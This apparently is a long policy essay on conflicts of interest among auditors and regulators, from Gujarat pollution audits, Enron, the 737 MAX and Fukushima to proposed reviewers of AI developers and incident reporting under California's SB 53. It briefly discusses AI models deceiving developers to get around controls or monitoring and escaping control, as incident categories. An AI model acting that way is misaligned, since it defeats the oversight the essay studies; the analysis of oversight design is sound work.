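The Gujarat trial lasted only two years, and the colleges might eventually have started to collude with the auditors. About 30% of plants in each group filed no audit in a given year. Still, the researchers tentatively estimated the benefits at $7,300 per plant and the costs at $1,300.

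The regulator approved changes to its system in 2012, according to 3ie, which helped fund the study. J-PAL reports that since March 2015, software has assigned auditors at random throughout the state, and plants have paid a fixed price. The experiment did not test having plants pay, because the researchers had raised the money for the central pool themselves.

India adopted random assignment of auditors in national rules in 2025. *The Environment Audit Rules, 2025*, an article by two law students in Law and Other Things, criticises a provision that lets a government official's findings override an auditor's when the two conflict. The official must give written reasons and get approval from a senior civil servant. The override could correct a lenient audit, but it could also protect a state-owned plant from a strict one. The rules don't require anyone to publish the audits, so outsiders may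 be unable to tell which has happened.

### Bias without corruption

Many of Gujarat's auditors were evidently making things up. Reviewers of AI developers may be much more scrupulous, and many chose the work because they worry about AI, but even an honest reviewer can favour a client.

In *Conflicts of Interest and the Case of Auditor Independence* (2006), Don Moore, Philip Tetlock, Lloyd Tanlu and Max Bazerman argued that auditors gradually come to see their clients' accounts as their clients do, and that this is a bigger problem than deliberate corruption. They called the process moral seduction. Accounting involves many judgement calls, and people tend to accept evidence for a conclusion they want and look for flaws in evidence against it. An auditor who lets a doubtful figure pass one year also finds it harder to object the next, because objecting would mean admitting the first mistake.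 NASA's engineers came to accept foam loss in much the same way.

In a 2002 article in Harvard Business Review, Bazerman, George Loewenstein and Moore described an experiment with 139 professional auditors. They gave the auditors ambiguous accounting cases and asked some to imagine that the company had hired them, and others to imagine that an outside party had. Those who imagined working for the company were about 30% more likely to conclude that its accounts followed the rules, even though they had no money at stake and no client to please. The cases were short and hypothetical, however, so we can't infer from them how large the bias is in a real audit, where colleagues and regulators may correct it.

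This kind of bias is hard to fix by telling people to be objective, since they already believe they are. Changing what they know when they first read the evidence may help. In a 1995 experiment on negotiation, Linda Babcock and colleagues gave pairs of people the file of a real lawsuit and asked them to agree on a settlement. 72% of pairs settled when the participants learned which side they were on before reading the file, compared with 94% when they learned it afterwards. This is another reason to give reviewers a blinded incident file before they learn whose incident it was.

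The Gujarat experiment is also somewhat encouraging. Duflo and colleagues saw it partly as a test of whether auditors' close ties to clients would survive a change in incentives. The auditors quickly changed their reports, though cheating for money may be easier to stop than sincere bias. A back-check can at least catch both, as long as the person doing it has no tie to the client.

### Financial auditing after Enron

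The energy company Enron went bankrupt in December 2001 after hiding large debts. Its auditor, Arthur Andersen, had earned $52 million from the company in 2000, more than half of it for work other than auditing. Congress responded in 2002 with the Sarbanes-Oxley Act.

The law moved the choice of auditor from a listed company's managers to a committee of independent directors. It banned auditors from selling most kinds of consulting to companies they audit. The partner in charge of an audit must hand over to someone else after five years, and a client must wait a year before hiring a member of the audit team as its chief executive or chief financial officer.

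Congress created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which inspects the largest audit firms every year and the others at least every three years. Listed companies and brokers fund it through a levy, so the inspectors do not depend on the firms they inspect. But each company still pays its own auditor. Three former heads of the Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates American financial markets, wanted companies to change audit firms regularly, but Congress did not require it.

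The inspections seem to have helped. Phillip Lamoreaux (2016) compared foreign auditors of US-listed companies in countries that let American inspectors in with those in countries that did not. Auditors the PCAOB could inspect were more willing to warn that a client might fail and to report weaknesses in its financial controls. The countries differed in other ways too, but this is better evidence than a comparison of American audits before and after 2002, because the Enron scandal had also just frightened companies and investors.

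PCAOB inspectors still found serious deficiencies in 46% of the audits they reviewed in 2023 and 39% in 2024. These figures overstate the problem, because inspectors mostly choose risky audits, and a deficiency means that the auditor lacked enough evidence, not that the accounts were wrong.

Between 2015 and 2017, KPMG staff used leaks from the PCAOB to learn which audits the regulator planned to inspect, and reworked some of the files beforehand. KPMG paid a $50 million penalty in 2019. A back-check is of little use if the reviewer knows in advance which work will be checked, which is presumably why the visits in Gujarat were unannounced.

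The reforms also reduced the number of auditors. Mark DeFond and Clive Lennox (2011) found that more than 600 small audit firms stopped auditing listed companies after the law passed. The firms that left had tended to do worse work, so investors may have benefited. But in a field with only a handful of reviewers, losing many of them would leave too few.

Duflo and colleagues wrote that in every market they knew of, the audited party hired its auditor directly. English local government is a partial exception. A central body appoints auditors for nearly all councils and sets the fees, so a council cannot dismiss an auditor for being strict. Yet only five of 467 audits of the 2022–23 accounts were finished by the deadline. Fees had fallen for years while the work became more complicated, and there were too few qualified auditors.

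### Who would review AI developers?

Several laws and bills would use private reviewers for AI. Each can be judged by who selects the reviewer, who pays it, who can dismiss it, and who re-examines its work.

The most detailed proposal is the *FRONTIER Act*, a bill introduced in the U.S. House of Representatives in July 2026. It has separate rules for two kinds of reviewer. Developers above a certain size would have to hire an auditor every year to check whether they had followed their own published safety framework. Neither the developer nor the auditor could have a financial interest in the other, and the developer could not make payment depend on the audit's result.

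That last rule is weaker than it sounds, because the developer could pay the full fee for a harsh report and hire a different reviewer the following year.

The very largest developers, those with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years, would also have to hire an independent verification organization. The Department of Commerce would license these private bodies to assess whether a developer adequately controls catastrophic risks. The verifier would report at least every six months and send each report to the department and the developer at the same time, which would make it harder for the developer to soften the report before the government saw it. The verifier would also have to describe any important limits on what it could see.

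A licence gives the government some power over the verifier. The department would have to revoke it if a material change compromised the verifier's independence from the AI industry. It would also have to revoke it if models the verifier had approved turned out to be inadequately controlled, unless the verifier had identified the problem, recommended a sufficient remedy, and could show that the developer had failed to carry it out. A verifier would therefore have a strong reason to record any weakness it found. But this incentive depends on somebody discovering the failure, and a dangerous system can run for a long time without an accident.

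The FRONTIER Act would also let the department order a further assessment to "reproduce or validate" a verifier's findings. The bill does not require this for any set share of reports. Nor does it require a different verifier to do the second assessment, and a firm that repeats its own work will probably repeat its mistakes.

The bill protects licensed verifiers from almost all lawsuits over catastrophic harm, so people harmed by an AI system would have little power over the verifier. The exception is wilful misconduct that causes death or serious injury, which a plaintiff would have to prove by clear and convincing evidence. This protection may be necessary to persuade anyone to do the job, since one lawsuit over a catastrophe could bankrupt a small firm. But financial auditors are careful partly because they can be sued, and verifiers would mostly lack that reason, which makes the missing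 back-check more important.

Developers would still choose their verifiers, and the bill does not limit how often they could switch. The department would have to write rules on conflicts of interest, which could partly address this problem. Congress's auditors would report every year on whether there were enough verifiers and whether they were independent enough.

In California, SB 813, as introduced in 2025, would have let the state's attorney general approve private bodies to certify AI models, and certification would have given a developer a defence against some injury claims. With several approved certifiers, a developer could have picked the easiest one, much as plants did in Gujarat, and the legal defence would have given it more reason to do so. AB 1405, also from 2025, would require AI auditors to enrol with a state agency and would let people report their misconduct. That might expose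 bad auditors, but developers would still hire their own auditors.

The FRONTIER Act would also override some state rules on transparency, audits and incident reports. Its sponsors list Illinois's SB 315 among the laws affected.

The White House accord, which President Trump and the heads of six technology companies signed on 29 September 2026, is voluntary, and no court can enforce it. The Associated Press reported that it covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. A company that replaced an auditor it disliked might face embarrassment but no penalty.

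Anthropic's and OpenAI's promises to host embedded evaluators are also voluntary. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, proposed such evaluators in an essay on 12 September, according to *The Law of Stop* (Perez, 2026). OpenAI has agreements with four organisations, which makes it harder to get rid of all its critics at once. But OpenAI chose the organisations, and no law stops it from letting an agreement lapse.

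| Arrangement | Who selects the reviewer | Who pays | Who can dismiss it | Who re-examines its work |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gujarat, old system | The plant | The plant | The plant | Rarely anyone |
| Gujarat, experiment | Researchers, at random | A central pool | Not the plant | Engineering colleges, for a random 20% of readings |
| American listed companies since 2002 | Independent directors | The company | Independent directors, in most cases | The PCAOB, for a sample of audits |
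| FRONTIER Act, yearly auditor | The developer | The developer, regardless of the result | The developer | Nobody in particular |
| FRONTIER Act, licensed verifier | The developer, from a licensed list | The developer, under rules still to be written | The developer. The government can also revoke the licence | The government can order another assessment |
| SB 813, as introduced | The developer, from an approved list | Probably the developer | The developer. The state can also withdraw approval | The state reviews the certifier |
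| AB 1405 | The developer | The developer | The developer | Nobody in particular, though people can report misconduct |
| White House accord | No enforceable rule | No enforceable rule | No enforceable rule | No enforceable rule |
| Embedded evaluators | The developer | No enforceable rule | The developer | No enforceable rule |

Every AI arrangement in the table leaves the choice of reviewer to the developer. The FRONTIER Act is the closest to the Gujarat reform because it includes licences and a power to order another assessment, but it lacks random assignment and pooled pay.

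### Levies, lotteries and their costs

Funding is probably the easiest part to fix. A company that barely met the FRONTIER Act's threshold for a very large developer would spend an average of $3.3 billion a year on AI. If a thorough review cost $20 million a year, that would be about 0.6% of the company's AI spending. A government agency could collect the money from all the developers and pay the reviewers a fixed fee.

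But with only about five companies paying, each would contribute a large share of the levy and have good reason to lobby for a smaller one. The English councils show what can happen when a central body sets fees too low. A flat fee also rewards a reviewer for doing as little as possible, so a levy needs back-checks even more than private payment does.

A lottery for choosing reviewers would stop developers from shopping around, but it needs enough qualified reviewers. Suppose there are six qualified organisations and each has a conflict of interest with two of the five developers. On average, fewer than four could review any given developer. If the developer's previous reviewer is also excluded, the lottery may be between only two or three organisations, and the developer could try to stay on good terms with all of them.

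Reviewers also need time to learn how a developer's systems work. Duflo and colleagues suggest assigning auditors for longer than a year where the work is this complicated. A non-renewable three-year term would give the reviewer time to learn without the hope of another contract. The reviewer's staff might still hope for jobs at the developer, so they would need a waiting period like the one in the Sarbanes-Oxley Act.

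A government could instead appoint the reviewers or employ them itself. It could compel access more easily than a private firm, and no developer could fire the reviewers. But a government is not neutral if it wants its companies to win a technological race or uses their models in its own military. Gujarat's court turned to private auditors because government inspections had not worked. A government would also have to compete for researchers with AI companies, which can pay a good one several times a public salary.

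A reviewer who takes no fee, such as METR in its investigation of the Hugging Face attack, still depends on the developer. A nonprofit needs the developer's permission to see anything, and access can be worth more than money to researchers who study AI. Donors pay the salaries, so the donors' interests matter too. Unpaid review may work for an occasional investigation, but charities seem unlikely to pay for a review of every large developer twice a year.

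All of these options draw on the same few people. The FRONTIER Act allows for this shortage by starting the deadline for hiring a verifier only after the department has licensed one with room for a client. It also lets verifiers subcontract work to specialists. Better pay might bring in more people. In Gujarat, more auditors volunteered for the new system than it had room for, partly because it paid almost twice the usual price. But learning to tell whether an AI agent has deceived its monitors may take years of experience that only the developers offer, whereas a chemist can learn to sample wastewater fairly quickly.

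While reviewers are scarce, it might make sense to let developers choose their own reviewers and to use the lottery only for back-checks. A government agency could randomly select a second organisation to redo part of every review, pay it from a levy and publish any disagreement. This would be weaker than the Gujarat reform, because a developer could still reward a lenient reviewer with another contract. But a back-check takes less work than a full review, and leniency would be much riskier for a reviewer who knew that another organisation would repeat some of the tests.

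## How a checking body comes to serve those it checks

Having a second organisation repeat some of a reviewer's tests helps little if both have the same reasons to go easy on the operator. Economists, lawyers and political scientists have studied capture for decades, and they disagree about its causes, how common it is and what would prove it.

### Why the industry turns up

In 1971 the economist George Stigler argued in *The theory of economic regulation* that industries generally obtain the regulation they want and that it works mainly for their benefit. Quotas on imported oil, for example, cost Americans at least $5 billion a year. That was about $25 each, too little for most people to organise over, but a refiner could gain a great deal of money. A politician who opposed the quotas would face determined opposition from refiners and win very few votes.

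Stigler's best evidence came from trucking. In the early 1930s, Texas and Louisiana limited trucks to a 7,000-pound load if they served two or more railway stations, and so competed with the railway, but allowed 14,000 pounds if they served only one. Across the country, weight limits tended to be stricter where the average rail haul was short, because trucks competed best there. He was less successful in explaining occupational licensing in a similar way. More than half of the effects he estimated were not statistically significant.

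Safety findings fit this pattern. The people a faulty system might harm are scattered and usually don't yet know they are at risk, while the operator knows what it could lose from a finding. In *Cultural Capture and the Financial Crisis*, the law professor James Kwak (2014) quotes the head of an American financial regulator on the 475 meetings the agency held over five months while writing new rules. More than 90% were probably with large institutions or corporations.

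Stigler also expected established firms to seek rules that keep competitors out. A large AI developer might sincerely support an expensive safety review and still be glad that a smaller rival couldn't afford one, so a checking body could be strict and also captured by the firms it checks.

Carrigan and Coglianese point out in *George J. Stigler, "The Theory of Economic Regulation"* that Stigler never used the phrase "regulatory capture" in his article, though people now associate it with him. He thought it was useless to lecture officials about the public interest. He wrote that the public would have to change the political support for a commission and stop rewarding its members for their services to the industry to get different decisions.

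### An adjudicator who hides evidence

*The Politics of Government Decision-Making* (Laffont and Tirole, 1988) models this idea about rewards mathematically. Congress regulates a firm but cannot see how cheaply the firm could produce. An agency sometimes finds proof, which it can show to Congress or hide by saying that it found nothing. It cannot forge proof. If the firm can produce cheaply and Congress doesn't know, the firm keeps extra profit, some of which it can share with the agency in return for hiding the proof.

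A firm can influence the agency that checks it without offering a bribe. Laffont and Tirole list other means: future jobs, friendships with officials, a promise not to criticise the agency in public, and campaign money for politicians who have influence over it.

In their model, a group has power over the agency only if it gains from keeping Congress ignorant. Customers who want the truth to come out have no reason to pay the agency to hide it. This suggests that an operator with a clean record has little reason to try to influence an adjudicator, while one with a dangerous safety gap has a strong reason to, so pressure on the adjudicator would be strongest in the cases that matter most.

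A simplified version with invented numbers can illustrate the choice facing an adjudicator who finds evidence of a failure. Hiding it is worth R to the operator, and a share k of that eventually reaches her, perhaps as a well-paid job. There is a chance q that somebody discovers what she did, in which case she loses F, which includes her licence, her reputation and her future earnings. If she cares only about money, she hides the evidence when:

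kR > qF

Suppose R is $50 million and k is 2%, so silence is worth $1 million to her. If the chance of discovery is 10%, she will report the failure only if discovery would cost her more than $10 million. If the chance is 50%, a loss of just over $2 million is enough.

Few people have $10 million to lose, so harsher penalties alone may not help. An adjudicator with $3 million to lose will report honestly only if the chance of discovery is above one in three. Back-checks can raise that chance far enough, but even if they never missed anything, they would have to cover more than a third of her cases.

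The person doing the back-check may also want a job with the operator. If back-checkers recheck half the cases but would themselves hide the evidence half the time, the chance of discovery is only 25%, and F must exceed $4 million. A back-check is therefore much more effective if the person doing it has no prospect of working for the operator.

A ban on taking jobs with the operator would reduce k. Another option is to reduce R, the amount a finding would cost the operator. The first result listed in the version Laffont and Tirole published in 1991 is that the way to respond to the threat of capture is to lower these stakes. If the finding would cost the operator $10 million instead of $50 million, a loss of $2 million is enough to deter the adjudicator even at a 10% chance of discovery. An adjudicator can more easily report a failure honestly if the report leads to a short pause than if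 it cancels a product. But a milder consequence also gives the operator less reason to prevent the failure.

In Laffont and Tirole's model, Congress relies on a reward instead of a penalty, outbidding the firm by paying the agency a bonus for producing the proof. In the example, slightly over $1 million per failure would be enough, even if nobody ever discovered a concealment. This works because the agency in the model cannot forge proof. A real adjudicator can exaggerate, and one who earned $1 million for each failure would probably find too many.

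### "No, I'm one of you"

An adjudicator can also favour an operator without hiding anything. Kwak studied the American agencies that loosened financial rules in the two decades before the 2007–2009 crisis. Many of their officials seem to have believed that freer markets were good for the public. He argues that the banks influenced this belief not only through argument and evidence, and calls the process cultural capture.

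Kwak describes three ways a checking body can come to serve those it checks. People trust members of their own group more, even when an experimenter assigned the groups at random. They defer to people of high status, even when the status is irrelevant. In one experiment, people made better offers to players labelled "stars" after a trivia quiz, although the labels were effectively random. They also find it harder to disappoint someone they will see again. Kwak quotes the blogger Steve Randy Waldman, who came away from a friendly meeting with Treasury officials feeling more sympathy for them and wrote that he had "been corrupted, a little".

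In 2010 a team setting up a new consumer protection bureau visited a large bank, where the bank's regulator kept staff. An executive from another of the bank's offices introduced himself to one of the regulator's employees, thinking the employee was from the bureau. The employee replied, "No, I'm one of you."

*Cultural capture among regulators*, a systematic review of 39 studies, groups the causes of capture under closeness, homogeneity, avoidance, identities and networks. Kwak expects such influences to matter most when a question is complicated and the agency has few people to work on it, because officials who cannot test an argument have to judge it by who is making it.

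This account makes different predictions from the hidden-evidence model. An official who wants a job is likely to favour firms that might hire her and try to hide it, whereas an official who shares the industry's outlook may favour firms that would never hire her and defend her decisions openly. Penalties will hardly affect the second official because she doesn't think she has done anything wrong. A back-check might still catch her mistakes, but only if the person doing it sees the industry differently.

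Kwak admits that his account is usually impossible to prove. Officials always have other reasons for their beliefs, and some of the policies he criticises were defensible at the time.

### What would prove capture?

In *Preventing Regulatory Capture*, Carpenter and Moss (2014) require three things to show that an industry has captured an agency: a definition of the public interest that somebody could challenge, evidence that policy moved away from that interest and towards the industry's, and evidence that the industry deliberately caused an appreciable part of the move. They think the standard people often use, that the agency's decisions please the industry, is far too low. A decision can help an industry by accident, or because it also helps the public.

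In 1892 Richard Olney, a corporate lawyer, wrote to a railway president advising against seeking the abolition of the new commission regulating railways, because he expected it to come to see things the railways' way as it got older. Writers have quoted the letter ever since as proof of regulatory capture, but it isn't evidence that Olney's prediction came true.

Carpenter and Moss also distinguish strong capture from weak capture. Under strong capture, the public would be better off with no regulation or a completely new system. Under weak capture, the industry's influence does harm, but the regulation is still better than nothing. They suspect that weak capture is common, which is a reason to repair agencies rather than abolish them. They call it corrosive capture when firms get rules weakened or left unenforced. The danger for an incident adjudicator is closer to this than to the entry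 barriers that worried Stigler.

Their standard may miss real cases, as they acknowledge, because firms rarely write down an intention to mislead the public. It would also exclude much of what Kwak describes unless the firms had intended it. A high standard makes sense before accusing particular officials, but lawmakers designing a new body do not need proof of capture before they limit the ways it could happen.

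### Boeing employees acting for the FAA

The two crashes of the Boeing 737 MAX, in October 2018 and March 2019, each began with a faulty sensor. The sensor caused software called MCAS to push the aircraft's nose down repeatedly, and the pilots could not recover. The FAA had certified the aircraft, but Boeing employees had done much of the work on the agency's behalf.

The FAA has long relied on manufacturers' engineers because it cannot hire enough of its own. Until 2009 it appointed the individual Boeing employees who acted on its behalf. Boeing then took over selecting and managing them. According to the House transportation committee's 2020 report on the Boeing 737 MAX, the Boeing unit they worked in had about 1,500 people, and the FAA office overseeing it had about 45.

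These employees were supposed to represent the FAA while Boeing controlled their pay and promotion. In a 2016 survey that the committee obtained, 39% of respondents said they had perceived undue pressure, and 29% worried about the consequences of reporting it. In a 2012 simulator test, a Boeing pilot took more than ten seconds to respond when MCAS activated wrongly, and he judged the result catastrophic. The committee found that several of the FAA's representatives at Boeing knew about this, but it found no evidence that they told the agency.

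Boeing also made MCAS much more powerful during development. The FAA staff who decided what training pilots needed did not know this, and they agreed to leave the software out of the pilots' manual. Boeing had a financial reason to keep training short, because it had promised Southwest Airlines a discount of $1 million per aircraft if pilots needed simulator training. That discount could have cost Boeing $150 million on Southwest's first order alone. In a 2021 settlement with prosecutors, Boeing admitted that two of its pilots had deceived the FAA about MCAS.

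Boeing influenced the FAA mainly through the information it gave the agency. Its conduct meets Carpenter and Moss's requirement of intent, but deceiving an agency is different from capturing it. FAA officials did not have the evidence, so they could not have been hiding it.

Other findings look more like capture. The committee reported that, after Boeing objected, FAA managers overruled their own engineers, who wanted better protection for the aircraft's rudder cables. In December 2018, after the first crash, an FAA analysis estimated that MCAS could cause about 15 more fatal crashes over the life of the fleet if it was not fixed. The agency had already warned pilots and told them how to respond, and it let the aircraft keep flying while Boeing worked on new software. The second crash came three months later. The managers may have sincerely thought the warning was enough, as Kwak's account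 would suggest, or they may have been unwilling to ground the country's most important new airliner.

Congress had also repeatedly urged the FAA to delegate more, and a law passed weeks before the first crash pushed it further. In December 2020 Congress changed course and made the people Boeing chose for this work subject to FAA approval. An expert panel reported in February 2024 that Boeing's new arrangements had made interference harder but still left room for retaliation.

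### Japan's nuclear regulator before Fukushima

On 11 March 2011 a tsunami flooded the Fukushima Daiichi nuclear plant and knocked out most of its power. Three reactors melted down. The Japanese parliament appointed an independent commission, which concluded in 2012 that the disaster was man-made and blamed collusion between the government, the regulators and the plant's owner, TEPCO.

Japan's nuclear regulator, the Nuclear and Industrial Safety Agency (NISA), belonged to the Ministry of Economy, Trade and Industry, which also promoted nuclear power. Officials rotated between NISA and the rest of the ministry every few years. An official who shut a reactor could soon be working under people whose energy policy depended on that reactor.

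The prospect of a job after retirement gave officials another reason for caution. Senior Japanese officials often moved to companies in the industries they had overseen, a practice known as *amakudari*, or "descent from heaven". The ministry counted 68 former officials who had taken jobs at power companies over about fifty years. That is not many per year, but it was enough for serving officials to know such jobs existed.

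The commission found that both NISA and TEPCO had known since 2006 that a tsunami higher than the plant's ground level could cut off all power. NISA did not order TEPCO to prepare for one. In the early 1990s another government safety body had decided that plants need not plan for a long loss of all power, and then asked the power companies to write the justification.

TEPCO also had information that NISA lacked. In 2008 its engineers calculated that a tsunami could reach 15.7 metres at the site, where ground level at the reactors was ten metres. TEPCO treated the figure as provisional and told NISA about it only on 7 March 2011, four days before the disaster.

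The evidence of capture is stronger in the Japanese case than in the Boeing case. The power companies lobbied the regulators through their trade association to avoid new safety rules, partly because the rules could interrupt operations and help opponents who sued them. The regulators knew about the danger and gave way. Their careers and the ministry's mandate to promote nuclear power gave them reasons to do so, and their dependence on the companies' expertise made it hard to argue back. This looks like what Carpenter and Moss call corrosive capture, and it may also have been strong capture, since Japan afterwards replaced the whole agency.

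### Where officials work next

Former officials move to industry in many countries. Kwak notes that 148 former employees of American financial regulators registered as lobbyists between 2009 and the middle of 2010. That count alone is not evidence that any of them had done favours for a future employer, but two studies compared what officials did in office with where they worked afterwards.

Haris Tabakovic and Thomas Wollmann (2018) studied examiners at the US Patent and Trademark Office, who decide whether inventions deserve patents. Many examiners later work for firms that apply for patents. Tabakovic and Wollmann found that examiners granted significantly more patents to the firms that later hired them. Much of this leniency extended to other firms that might have hired them but didn't, which suggests that examiners were trying to improve their job prospects rather than honouring a secret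 deal. These patents were also of lower quality, judging by how often later patents cited them.

Ed deHaan and colleagues (2015) found mostly the opposite when they followed the careers of 336 Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) lawyers who had worked on 284 civil cases about misleading accounts. The SEC tended to get tougher results when its lawyers later joined private firms that defended clients against it. Law firms want to hire people who win cases, which gives ambitious SEC lawyers a reason to be aggressive. The exception was the SEC's lawyers in Washington, who showed some signs of leniency.

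The two jobs differ in ways that could explain the results. A trial lawyer shows her skill in public against people who may want to hire her. A patent examiner who grants a weak patent pleases the applicant, and hardly anyone else notices. But deHaan and colleagues could study only cases that the SEC had brought, so they would have missed any favours its lawyers did by dropping cases early.

An incident adjudicator could be in either position. If she publishes a detailed report under her own name, other employers can see how good she is, and a severe but accurate finding may help her career. If her main output is a private decision to call an incident minor, she is more like the patent examiner.

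People also move from industry into the checking body. At one office of the Minerals Management Service, which regulated American offshore oil drilling, almost all the inspectors had worked for oil companies on the platforms they now inspected. Kwak quotes one employee as saying that some of them had been friends with people in the industry all their lives. The inspectors knew the equipment better than an outsider could, but it must have been hard for them to report violations by old friends.

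A complete ban on moving to industry would remove one temptation but drive away skilled people who don't want to give up their best job prospects. De Chiara and Schwarz (2023) favour a conditional restriction in *A Dynamic Theory of Regulatory Capture*, which analyses regulators who rely on experts able to hide evidence. The threat of a restriction would still deter capture, but skilled regulators would not always lose good job opportunities. An incident adjudicator, for example, might be allowed to move only if a review of her past decisions found no problems.

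### Taking promotion away from safety regulators

Governments have often responded to capture by separating the officials who promote an industry from those who keep it safe. The best-known example is the US Atomic Energy Commission, which from 1954 was supposed to both encourage and regulate private nuclear power. In the mid-1960s the commission had experts update an official estimate of the damage from a severe reactor accident. The new estimate was much worse, and the commission did not release it until 1973. It had its own reason to withhold the estimate, because publication would have hurt the industry it was trying to build.

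In 1974 Congress abolished the Atomic Energy Commission and gave safety regulation to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) and promotion of nuclear power to an energy research agency that later became part of the Department of Energy. The split took effect in January 1975, but most of the people regulating reactors stayed the same. After the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in 1979, a presidential commission under John Kemeny found that some of the old promotional outlook still influenced the NRC.

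The FAA is a clearer example of how a regulator can remain under industry and political pressure after losing its duty to promote the industry. Congress removed that duty in 1996, after a ValuJet crash in Florida killed 110 people. When the FAA certified the 737 MAX two decades later, it still depended on Boeing's engineers, and members of Congress still complained when certification was slow.

Japan made more changes at once. In 2012 it replaced NISA with a Nuclear Regulation Authority outside the economy ministry and adopted a rule, with some exceptions, that staff could not return to ministries that promote nuclear power. In 2024 the new authority blocked a reactor restart for the first time, because the owner of the Tsuruga plant could not rule out an active fault beneath it. NISA probably would not have made that decision, though one refusal does not prove that the new authority is independent.

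A regulator can also return to promoting the industry it oversees. In 2024 Congress told the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) to rewrite its mission statement to say that regulation should not unnecessarily limit the use of nuclear power. This may be a reasonable response to an agency that gives too much weight to risk, as people tend to do when delay does not harm them. It also gives licence applicants a new argument against the NRC's engineers.

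Some bodies that check AI sit in departments with a similar conflict. Britain's AISI belongs to a department that also tries to attract AI investment. Under the FRONTIER Act, the Department of Commerce, whose job is to promote American business, would license private reviewers of AI developers.

### Warning signs, and AI evaluators

Outsiders can rarely see an adjudicator's motives, but they can watch for conditions and habits that accompanied capture elsewhere.

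| Warning sign | Earlier example | AI evaluators in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| The operator controls the evidence | TEPCO's tsunami estimate | Yes, almost entirely |
| The operator helps decide which risks count | Power companies justified ignoring a long blackout | Partly. OpenAI limited the questions about the Hugging Face attack |
| Staff move between the checker and the operator | Japanese officials and power companies | Yes, in a small labour market |
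| Staff work inside the operator | Bank examiners | Yes, for embedded evaluators |
| Managers overrule specialists after the operator objects | Rudder cables on the 737 MAX | Outsiders cannot tell |
| The checker worries about losing the operator's cooperation | Airlines and their FAA supervisors | Yes. The METR team disclosed this worry |
| Mistakes mostly favour the operator | Pollution auditors in Gujarat | Unknown, because nobody has to repeat the tests |

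Even if an evaluator accepts no fee, developers can reward it with continued access to unreleased models. In the concealment model, that access is part of k.

The labour market adds to the problem. Beth Barnes, who founded METR, and Geoffrey Irving, who became AISI's chief scientist, had both worked at OpenAI. Their experience is one reason people take their organisations' work seriously. But when an evaluator leaves for a better-paid job, the obvious employers are often the companies she has been testing. Someone from another evaluation organisation who rechecks her work may have the same few employers in mind.

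All three of Kwak's influences are present too. Researchers at the developers have high status in the field, and evaluators often know them socially. An evaluator who spends months in a developer's office could begin to feel like a colleague, as the bank examiner seems to have done. The subject is also complicated, and evaluation organizations have few staff. Kwak expects officials to rely on trust in these conditions.

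Some influences help keep a checking body independent. Kwak contrasts bank regulators with staff at the US Environmental Protection Agency, many of whom took the job because they wanted to protect the environment. Many AI evaluators likewise chose the work because they think AI is dangerous, and a reputation for toughness may help them raise money from donors. But developers' safety teams include many people with the same fears. An evaluator could be very worried about AI and still trust a particular team too much because its members seem to share her values.

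None of this meets Carpenter and Moss's standard for calling evaluators captured. METR and Redwood's researchers published findings that embarrassed OpenAI, and AISI reported that GPT-6 Astra carried out more simulated attacks than the model before it. OpenAI deliberately narrowed the Hugging Face investigation, but the investigators disclosed the limits. A captured body would have had good reason to play them down.

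Evaluators could make capture easier to detect by publishing their staff's previous and next employers, the drafts they send to developers, and the comments they get back. If nearly every change made a report milder, readers could ask why. The most useful evidence would come from random back-checks by people from outside the field's usual employers, such as university security researchers or government engineers. Honest mistakes should make models look too dangerous as well as too safe, so if nearly all the mistakes made them look too safe, the evaluator would need to explain the pattern, whether or not anyone meant to help the developer.

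## Who decides about AI incidents under current laws and bills

Outsiders can check an evaluator's work on an incident only after someone has recognised the incident. California, New York and the European Union have passed laws that require AI developers to report serious incidents. All three let the developer decide first whether an event qualifies, but they differ in how much has to go wrong before it does and in who can overrule a developer that doesn't report.

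### California's four kinds of incident

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), usually called SB 53, took effect in January 2026. It applies to developers of "frontier models", general-purpose models that took more than 10^26 computing operations to train. They must report any "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services. There are four kinds:

- Someone changes, steals or gains unauthorised access to a model's weights (the numbers that determine how it behaves), and this "results in death or bodily injury".
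- Harm results from "the materialization of a catastrophic risk".
- The developer loses control of a model, "causing death or bodily injury".
- A model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that "demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk".

A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable risk that a single incident will kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or do more than $1 billion in property damage. The incident must also involve the model giving expert help with a weapon of mass destruction, escaping control, or carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight. If an AI agent hacked a bank, did $900 million of damage, and hurt nobody, the developer could reasonably argue that none of the first three categories applied.

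The fourth category is the only one that clearly covers near misses. It excludes deception during "an evaluation designed to elicit this behavior", which is sensible because testers often provoke models into deceiving them. But the developer has to judge whether deception outside such a test shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe, and SB 53 provides nothing like the NRC's colour bands to guide that judgement.

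A developer has 15 days to report after "discovering the critical safety incident". If somebody is in imminent danger of death or serious injury, it must tell the police or another suitable authority within 24 hours. Because the reporting period starts at discovery, poor monitoring can postpone the duty to report, and a developer that takes three months to notice an incident has missed no deadline.

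The report must explain why the incident qualifies. A developer that decides an incident does not qualify files no report, so the state may never see its reasoning. A developer that learns more later "may file an amended report" but does not have to. The lack of a duty to update could matter a great deal after a complicated incident. For example, METR's understanding of the Hugging Face attack was still changing in mid-August, almost four weeks after OpenAI first disclosed it.

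### Overruling a developer that stays silent

Under SB 53, the Office of Emergency Services must review developers' reports and may review reports from the public. The law doesn't give it power to demand logs, reclassify an event or order a repair.

The state's attorney general can sue a large developer, one with more than $500 million in yearly revenue, for failing to report an incident. A court could then decide that the developer should have reported the event. The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, which is less than 0.2% of such a company's revenue. Smaller developers of frontier models have the same duty to report, but the penalty does not apply to them.

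The attorney general would first have to learn of the incident, perhaps from an employee. SB 53 prohibits retaliation against staff responsible for managing the risk of critical safety incidents if they go to the attorney general with reasonable cause to believe that their employer has broken the law or created a serious danger. The engineer who noticed the three-day monitoring outage might not have that responsibility. Even if she did, an outage in which no model deceived anyone and nobody got hurt is not one of the four kinds of incident, so her employer would not have to report it.

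An early California State Assembly analysis of SB 53 describes a version that sent the reports to the attorney general, and a later analysis describes the switch to the emergency office. Developers may be more candid with an office that does not sue them, as pilots are with NASA. But the office can pass reports on to other state agencies, and SB 53 does not bar the attorney general from using them against the company.

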